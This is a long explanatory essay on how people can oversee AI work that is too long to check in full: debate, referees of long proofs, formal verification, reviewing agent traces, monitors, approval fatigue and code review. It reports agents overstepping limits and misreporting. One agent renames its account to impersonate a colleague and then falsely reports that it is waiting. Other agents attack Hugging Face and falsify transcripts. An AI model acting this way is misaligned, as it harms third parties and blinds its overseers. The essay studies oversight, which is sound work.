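Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on amplified oversight at Google DeepMind, distinguish two ways to combine people and AI systems. In *rater assistance*, a person gives the verdict, and an AI assistant points out flaws or does part of the checking. In *hybridization*, people and AI systems judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use for each case, for example based on how confident each is.

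The danger in rater assistance is that the person relies on the assistant too much or too little. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of the questions in the payroll review. A reviewer who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time and contributes nothing. If she catches half of its mistakes, she gains five percentage points, but she loses that gain if she also overrules one in 18 of its correct verdicts. If she catches only a fifth of its mistakes, overruling one in 45 of its correct verdicts is enough to cancel the gain. With little time per question, following the assistant may be the sensible choice, but her approval then adds no protection.

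Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented problems. But in the single-round paper, Parrish and colleagues cite a finding that explanations from an AI system didn't significantly improve people's accuracy when the system and the people were about equally good at the task. In many of the cases where assistance helped, the system was better at the task than the people it advised, so simply following its advice would also have helped.

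Hybridization avoids this problem because the person never sees the AI's verdict, but it needs a reliable sign of who is right, and the person's confidence can be one. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Since they were right on 88% of all questions, they must have been right on about 77% of the ones where they were less confident. If an AI rater was right on 85% of these less confident questions, handing them over would raise overall accuracy to about 91%. This approach fails if the AI is weak on the same questions as the people, or if people are overconfident. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

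One reader of Bridgers and colleagues' post questioned whether people need to take part at all. He argued that an AI system good enough to predict a committee's decision could use its prediction instead, as Arthur does with Hugh, and that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate without asking people. They agreed that people might take part less often once someone had checked the predictions, but expected checks to continue because values change and systems drift.

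### More minutes or a longer plan

Of the experiments above, only Parrish and colleagues' pilot tried different time limits for human judges, and its longest limit was two minutes. The stories were all about the same length. The results therefore can't be used to plot accuracy against time or length.

QuALITY selected hard questions by keeping those that most people got wrong with 45 seconds per story. People without a time limit got 89% of these right. This hints that larger differences in time matter a great deal, but much of the gap comes from selecting questions that hurried readers had got wrong.

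The payroll reviewer has more time per word than any of the judges who had a time limit. If the record of each step takes ten words, the plan has a million words, which is as long as 200 of these stories. Her forty hours give her 12 minutes per story's length, compared with 90 seconds to five minutes in the experiments. But her task is harder because a QuALITY question is about one story, whereas the two steps that leak the salary file are about 118 story lengths apart. None of these experiments required a judge to connect information that far apart.

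The judges also knew that exactly one of two answers was right, and that each was equally likely beforehand. A reviewer has no alternative to compare a plan with, and most plans may be good. Suppose the reviewer correctly judges 88% of good plans and 88% of bad ones. If one plan in 100 is bad, about 93% of the plans she rejects will be good.

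## Referees who spent years on very long proofs

The judges in those experiments read a few thousand words at most, but referees of mathematical proofs sometimes spend years on a single proof. A proof can fail at any step, so refereeing a long one is much like searching a 100,000-step plan for a single fatal step.

### Twelve referees and 300 pages

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. According to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024), the full proof consists of a 300-page text and three computer programs. One program lists every arrangement of neighbouring spheres that could belong to a counterexample, another rules these arrangements out, and the third proves about a thousand inequalities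 used in the argument. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) puts Hales's code at more than 50,000 lines. Ferguson wrote 137,000 lines of code to do many of the calculations separately.

Twelve referees took on the review, most of which took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. Hales writes that they finally "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

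In a foreword, the journal's editors wrote that the referees had tested specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. The referees had gained "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right. (They are often said to have been 99% certain, but the published verdict gives no percentage.) However, they couldn't reliably check every step. The proof contained a large number of inequalities with little internal structure, inside a complicated tree of cases, so confirming one inequality presumably gave little reason to trust the next. Around the same time, the *Annals of Mathematics* announced that its referees might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line. They would instead look at how the authors had guarded against errors.

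The referees therefore relied on a sample, which can easily miss a single flaw, and on their understanding of the strategy. Unlike a payroll reviewer who reads random steps, a referee who sees why the approach should work has reason to expect that a broken step can be repaired.

Hales's group found a gap in the original proof while preparing a more detailed version. The original proof treated certain regions as simple polygons without fully showing that this was justified. The repair takes up about 13 pages of the 2009 paper, and the theorem still holds.

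### A computer as referee

Hales had lost patience well before publication, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a *formal proof*, in which a computer checks every inference back to the axioms of mathematics. People first have to write out all the steps that mathematicians normally skip as obvious, then translate the result into the language of a *proof assistant*, the program that checks it.

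Flyspeck mainly used a proof assistant called HOL Light. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) explains that HOL Light accepts a theorem only if its kernel, a core of a few hundred lines of code, can derive it from three axioms by ten rules of inference. A mistake elsewhere in the software can stop a proof from going through, but it can't make a false step pass. In cross-examination, Bob has to find the wrong step before the judge can check it, whereas a proof assistant checks every step.

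The project finished in 2014 and produced about half a million lines of code. It took an estimated 20 work-years, which at 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 hours, or a thousand of the payroll reviewer's forty-hour weeks. That is about 133 hours for each page of the 300-page text, including the work on the programs. The inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run on other machines gave identical results.

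Much of the work went into changing the proof. As Hales added the detail that a computer needs, his text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a different way of dividing up space, which needed longer calculations but a much shorter text, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Because Flyspeck verified the new version, Hales and colleagues don't claim that the original was free of errors.

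They corrected hundreds of small errors, and the most significant one was in the part of the original proof that the 2009 paper had repaired. They also found a bug in the program that lists possible counterexamples, which had made an early draft of the new proof miss two cases. The original calculation had never triggered the bug, so testing the old program by its results would not have exposed it.

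### A 15,000-page proof with a part missing

A *group* is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, and a theorem called the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

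Daniel Gorenstein, one of those mathematicians, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, although a key part was missing. Others filled the gap only in 2004, with a proof of 1,221 pages, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press. The missing part was about 8% as long as the whole proof. A referee could have correctly approved any one of the articles, because the fault was a part missing from all of them. The missing backup in the payroll plan is the same kind of fault.

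Other faults lasted even longer. Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, used dozens of AI agents to translate the classification into the language of Lean, a proof assistant, and published the result in October 2026. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. If all 96 were in the original 15,000 pages, that would be about one every 156 pages. But Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports 34 major logical deviations. The two counts may use different standards.

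At least one error was more than a misprint. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu names a group for which one of the argument's central claims is false, and dates the argument to 1986, so the flaw stood in print for 40 years. Axiom's team proved the theorem another way, with help from two specialists in the field.

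Formal proofs now take far less time to produce:

| Theorem | Lines of code | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | about 0.5 million | 11 years, with about 20 work-years of labour |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 13 million | 11 days in September 2026, then 30 hours in November |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 43 million | 24 days |

AI agents wrote the code for the last two. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, from Anthropic, whose agents did that work, says people had expected it to take years. If formal checking always took the 40,000 hours that Flyspeck did, it would be impractical for almost any plan. If AI systems can do most of that work, hardly any of it has to take up the judge's limited time.

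### Hundreds of proofs in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that a typical result used about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, which would be roughly 156 of the 372. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

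Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that argument. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the mistakes, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts for the three withdrawals. Infobae still counted three withdrawn papers at the end of November. That isn't strong evidence that the rest are right, because the count also depends on how many of the papers anyone has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a formal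 version.

The papers are also slow to read because even experts can struggle to understand them. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. If an expert needed one working week for each of the roughly 216 results without a formal proof, checking them all would take more than four years of work. A person would need far longer to find the proofs, but a model that takes three hours per result produces them much faster than people can read them.

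### What a person still has to read

A proof assistant shows that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but a person has to decide whether the conclusion, as written in code, matches what people meant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) stated on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's formal proofs.

A theorem's statement can be much shorter than its proof. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery.

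For the Kepler conjecture, Flyspeck's statement defines a packing as a set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres with radius 1. It then says that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every radius *r* ≥ 1, a spherical container of that radius holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

of these points. The container has *r*³ times the volume of one sphere, so dividing by *r*³ gives the share of space that the spheres can fill. As the container grows, the second term becomes negligible, and the first is π/√18, or about 0.74.

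If somebody had typed 3 instead of 2 for the distance, the spheres could never touch. The theorem would still be true and the computer would still accept a correct proof of it, but it would no longer be the Kepler conjecture. To guard against such slips, Hales and colleagues had the computer prove basic facts about the definitions, for example that the square root of a number, multiplied by itself, gives that number. They thought the weakest point in their work was a statement that someone had translated by hand from one proof assistant to another.

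People have checked some of the newer statements quickly. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied 15 days later, after checking that the formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and they said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. The referees of the Kepler proof were in nearly the opposite position, since they were convinced of the approach but couldn't vouch for every step.

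An even longer proof took one day to check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so running a proof through several kernels reduces the risk that a bug lets a wrong proof pass.

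A correct formal proof can still leave a reader misinformed. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. So anyone who studied the paper was reading an argument that the computer hadn't checked. The payroll reviewer would make the same mistake if she read the agent's account of its migration and assumed that a successful automatic check had covered that account.

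### From theorems to plans

Formal checking also works for some software. Hales and colleagues compare Flyspeck with projects that verified a compiler and the core of an operating system. An agent might supply a formal proof that its migration program copies every salary record unchanged. The reviewer would then need to read the statement being proved and its definitions, but not the steps that move the records.

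That saves time only if the statement is short and she can tell whether it is the right one. If it covers only the payroll folder, for example, the agent could prove it and still leave a copy of the salaries in a public temporary folder. Mathematicians had spent centuries agreeing on what a sphere, a distance and a prime number are. But as Wentworth objected, stating exactly what the buyer of a program wants may be as much work as writing the program.

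Plans also contain steps that can't be checked by exact rules, whereas HOL Light needs only ten rules of inference to check whether one line of a proof follows from another. For example, two experienced buyers may disagree about whether an agent should send a supplier a firm reminder in March or wait until April, even after they see what happened.

Hales and Ferguson also had different motives from an agent hiding a flaw. They wrote separate programs to catch each other's bugs, and they accepted responsibility for every possible error. Their referees could treat a clean sample as evidence about the rest of the proof because nobody had chosen where to put the mistakes. A formal proof is less exposed to deliberate errors, since the kernel rejects a false step whatever its author intended, but an author could still slip in an extra axiom or a misleading definition. For this reason, under a proposal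 for auditing Flyspeck that Hales and colleagues quote, an auditor "must assume malicious intent".

Proving a theorem about spheres also doesn't change the spheres. A proof about the payroll plan would have to assume that the new database stores what it receives and that no employee changes a record during the copying. If an assumption is false, the migration can fail even though the proof is valid. A proof about a negotiation with suppliers would have to assume how other people will respond, which is nearly everything of interest.

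Finally, mathematicians can repair a proof years later. Strictly speaking, one false step breaks a proof, but the theorem may still be true and somebody may find another way to prove it, as happened with the Kepler conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups. In contrast, if the payroll agent deletes the only complete set of records at step 60,000, a reviewer who discovers the error afterwards can't restore them.

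## People reviewing the work of long-running AI agents

A referee can't safely skip any line of a proof, because one false line can break it, but most steps in an agent's run have no lasting effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a program was stored, then copy the program and start a server. The agent, which was using the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent a question addressed to Alex to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, and the agent had not copied the program.

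Only two of the 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. At one minute per action, the reviewer would need 98 minutes to read the whole trace, and for most of that time she would be reading about an agent that was waiting. With a list of outside changes, she could see in two minutes that the agent had renamed an account nobody had asked it to touch. To understand why the task failed, she would also have to compare the message's recipient with the name in it and realise that nobody had asked Alex.

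Wang and colleagues argue that no single count of steps defines a long task. Length can be a sign of trouble, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In the payroll migration, most of the 100,000 steps might copy one record each, while 300 delete something or change who can open a file. The reviewer could read those 300 in five hours, but she would miss half of the salary leak if her list left out copies the agent makes within the company's own system, like the one at step 12,000.

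Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly attempts to answer questions using the web and other tools, to find out where mistakes start. The typical mistake occurred 18% of the way through a run but didn't show in the result until much later. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

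This is encouraging for reviewers because the evidence is often there to find. But Wang and colleagues examined only failed runs, so they don't know how often successful runs contain evidence that looks just as damning. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and no person has repeated any of it as a check. Wang and colleagues also left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". A trace of 200,000 characters has about 33,000 words and takes a little over two hours to read. If the payroll trace has ten words per step, it is 30 times that length.

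### Choosing what a person should check

If a person can read only a small part of a trace, someone or something has to choose that part. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models do this. They call such a model a *monitor*. It has to name the decisions a user ought to verify and point to the evidence. Their benchmark consists of three sets of 100 programming cases:

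- *SpecGAP*: the researchers deleted about five requirements from the description of each task and left the finished program unchanged. The monitor has to find choices in the program that the description no longer settles, such as how to score an unanswered question.
- *SilentSwap*: they changed five behaviours of each program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests. One program, for example, might accept answers with a similar meaning where the description demands an exact match.
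- *FeedbackTrace*: they took real sessions in which a user objected to something an agent had done, and cut off each record just before the objection. The monitor has to name the decision the user was about to question, such as deleting saved data while tidying up.

Sun and colleagues also built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a tool that organises the record before the monitor reads it. An ordinary program, not a language model, cuts the record into pieces and notes where each came from. It then joins pieces that belong to the same activity. In a session, an activity consists of the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. In program code, it consists of a condition, an operation and its result. The tool groups related activities and links the groups. For code, it shows the monitor the groups that match the task description and any groups directly linked to them. For a session,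 it sorts the activities by task, in their original order. Each finding points back to the original passage, so a person can read it without having to trust a summary.

In the real sessions, Sun and colleagues counted how often a monitor pointed to at least one of the passages in the answer key:

| Monitor | With the original record | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
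| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |

No model scored above 61% overall. Without the graph, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third, where a typical record had about 86,000 tokens. With the graph, their average on the longest third was 11 percentage points higher. A payroll trace of a million words would be about 15 times as long as those records.

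The answer key for these sessions contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. A monitor therefore gets no credit for finding decisions that the user overlooked, which are the ones a reviewer most needs help with. The planted changes in SilentSwap avoid this problem, but they are less like the choices a real agent makes.

Sun and colleagues added the tool to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for five research tasks. In one, the plan didn't say whether to favour accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found). This came up in the review, and the user chose accuracy. In another, the checks of a connection to an online service had passed only because they reused saved responses. Codex without the tool disclosed none of the five problems. But the researchers based the tasks on already documented problems, and they didn't measure whether reviewers who use the tool catch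 more mistakes or need less time.

### Four minutes with a finished trace

Other researchers have timed people checking an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with twelve people each, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows each of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, people worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained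 two.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of the wrong answers. With a list of requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, but took about nine minutes per wrong answer instead of seven. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it looks the same whether the agent searched the right website and read the page correctly or searched the right website and misread it.

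For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them with the new display, and had about five minutes per answer:

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
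| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (from 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that the researchers published.)

With either display, people caught just over half of the wrong answers. The new display helped them catch errors about 40 seconds faster, but it also made them more confident in their judgment when they missed one. A likely reason for the added confidence is that the display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the agent was wrong. A payroll reviewer who receives a list of completed checks from the agent has the same problem.

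Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves. That is possible when the task is to look up the price of an aquarium pass, but a reviewer can't redo 100,000 steps. Several participants also said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life.

Better displays help people find facts in a trace. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about ten real coding runs in 44 seconds on average with VibeTrace, a visual display, and in 100 seconds with the agent's ordinary log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people were 74 seconds faster at questions about the files an agent had produced, with no sign that they became less accurate. People in both studies were given the questions, whereas a reviewer has to decide what to ask. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat record with a diagram of the agent's workflow. The diagram helped most clearly with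 the two tasks in which the mistake changed the workflow. In one of the other tasks, the agent had accepted a fictional place on someone's CV as a real European location, a mistake that a diagram of the steps is unlikely to reveal.

### Approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which in principle lets a person check every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have received many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

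The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something else. To test attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and once per session it replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

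A reviewer who approves the payroll migration step by step would get past her 50th request within the first 0.1% of the plan. After that, if she behaved like these testers, she would have about a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous step. A person who carefully reads a random 2.4% of the steps has a 2% chance, so asking the reviewer about every step would help very little.

Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. From the published counts, it is possible to work out how much the two sets of misses overlap:

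| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A person who reviewed every command after the classifier would therefore have caught 6 of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 if people's misses had been independent of the classifier's.

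A company produced these figures and published them to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The announcement doesn't include the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't protecting projects of their own. Still, the danger was obvious in every case, which should have made the task easier than spotting that a harmless-looking step will expose a file copied 59,000 steps earlier.

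A person could check an agent's work at intervals. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a small study of people using an agent, participants dealt with a failure by going through the history from beginning to end to find the mistake, then correcting it and having the agent redo the work. Each check takes time, but longer gaps between checks make this search longer.

Invented numbers show how the two costs trade off. Suppose each check of the payroll migration takes ten minutes and always reveals whether something has gone wrong since the last one. The reviewer then searches the steps since that check at one minute each, and finds the mistake halfway through on average. If she checks every *k* steps and the agent makes *m* mistakes, she needs

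10 × 100,000/*k* + *m* × *k*/2 minutes.

| Mistakes in 100,000 steps | Best number of steps between checks | Total human time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,414 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 447 | 75 hours |
| 100 | 141 | 236 hours |

If she checked only at the end, finding a single mistake would take about 833 hours. With the best interval between checks, forty hours are enough for two mistakes but not for three. This agrees with the participants' preference for checking less often when the agent was more accurate. But the calculation assumes that a ten-minute check never misses anything, and people who spent four minutes on much shorter traces missed nearly half of the wrong answers. It also assumes that the agent can redo the work, so the reviewer would need an extra check before any irreversible step.

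### When the code arrives faster than the reviewers

Software developers routinely review their colleagues' code, and some now have to review far more than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output. The number of pull requests (proposed batches of changes) rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and AI systems wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

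The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The study concludes that the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review, and that human reviewers had not become faster. Reviewers spent more time on AI-written changes, which took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Those changes were also larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41.

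Meanwhile, the company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share it later undid, or *reverted*, didn't rise. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, because people would probably have reverted more changes if the new code had regularly broken the company's products.

The acceptance and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the reviews were good. A reviewer who approves everything keeps the acceptance rate high. Developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, and often they fix the problem with another change instead. A security hole that nobody has found does not raise the revert rate. The company may also have chosen low-risk changes to go without human review, and if it chose well, the revert rate would be expected to stay flat. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to plant known faults or have experts re-examine a random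 sample of the accepted changes.

The pattern is less clear outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs, but the difference disappeared when the study weighted the data by contributor. For a group of highly automated contributors, which the study calls "fleet operators", the share fell below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout. This group's share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference from other contributors. People also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests less attention,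 although cleaner code would have the same effect. Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests and pressure from newcomers who submit AI-written code with little effort.

### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside investigators to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of people reviewing a record far too long to read in full.

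Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them. Reading the messages at ten seconds each would have taken 194 hours. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, many of them several million tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read them.

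The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which often managed further agents of their own. The computation cost roughly $400,000, or about $2,800 for each hour the investigators had. The AI agents picked out patterns and a small number of passages for people to inspect. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they found both the messages and the analysis hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR acknowledges that they had to defer substantially to the AI agents.

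Some of the AI agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR expects that other errors remain. It believes that a reasonable person with enough time wouldn't have made most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help.

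The helpers were also not independent of the agents under investigation, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them. Agents had also experimented with falsifying the transcripts, altering small parts of at least 7% of them. An automatic search found these cases, and the investigators know it missed others.

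METR's confidence varied with the kind of question. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, and contained a little over 90% of that activity. Random sampling is better suited to estimating a proportion like this than to finding a single decisive message. METR relied more on stories that the AI agents had selected for its account of what the agents were thinking and planning, and it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could examine by hand.

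More time and data changed the result. The investigators originally planned to stay for two days. A verdict at that point would have relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected by searching for signs of the attack. The investigators came back twice and substantially revised their report each time, and on the last visit they received most of the other transcripts.

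### Work that people cannot grade well

With enough time, people could have checked METR's findings against the transcripts, but for some work even unlimited time with the record might not be enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about plans to have AI agents do the research that is supposed to make later, more capable AI systems safe. That research would produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system isn't secretly pursuing its own objective. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

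Their argument concerns *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Physics in the 19th century was hard to supervise, because physicists widely believed, without evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether, and more reviewers with the same training would have approved the same mistake.

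Two such tasks matter especially for a safety assessment. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster, so they test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and then have to judge how much that reveals about the danger. They also have to combine many results whose errors may be related. If ten studies all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. The uncertainty reported in each study may be correct, so a reviewer who checks the studies one at a time would find nothing wrong.

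Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share training and data, so their errors are more correlated than those of different people. Agents can also produce far more studies, which makes these correlations harder to find, and people may be unable to follow some of their arguments.

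In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Physicists dropped the aether, for example, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction can't be relied on here, because the mistake may come to light only after someone has put a dangerous system to use. Their argument would be weaker if developers could release systems gradually and recover from failures, since flawed assessments would then do less damage. The payroll company can limit the damage in this way because it can try the migration on a copy first.

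Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies other than more training on people's approval, which would only reward work that looks right. The first is *generalisation*, which means training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on them to be equally careful with tasks that people can't. Nobody can directly test whether this has worked, so researchers would need a way to predict it. The second is to improve the judgement itself with debate or by dividing the task. But neither narrowing a debate to one small disputed claim nor examining each study separately is a good way to find out how the errors of many studies are related. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

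Some fuzzy work becomes easier to judge when experts describe in advance what good work looks like. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three language models grade 92 runs in which agents turned designs into websites. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the graders scored 0.46 with criteria written by a model and 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers. The engineers named events that anyone can look for in a trace, such as whether the agent had recorded the design's colours and fonts before it began to build. Closer agreement means that the grade depends less on which model gives it, but it doesn't prove that the grade is right, because all three models can share a mistake.

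Payroll experts could write similar criteria, for example that the agent must list everyone who can open a salary file before changing any permissions. A reviewer could check this in minutes. It would be much harder to name an event in the record of a year-long negotiation that shows whether the company could have got a better deal.
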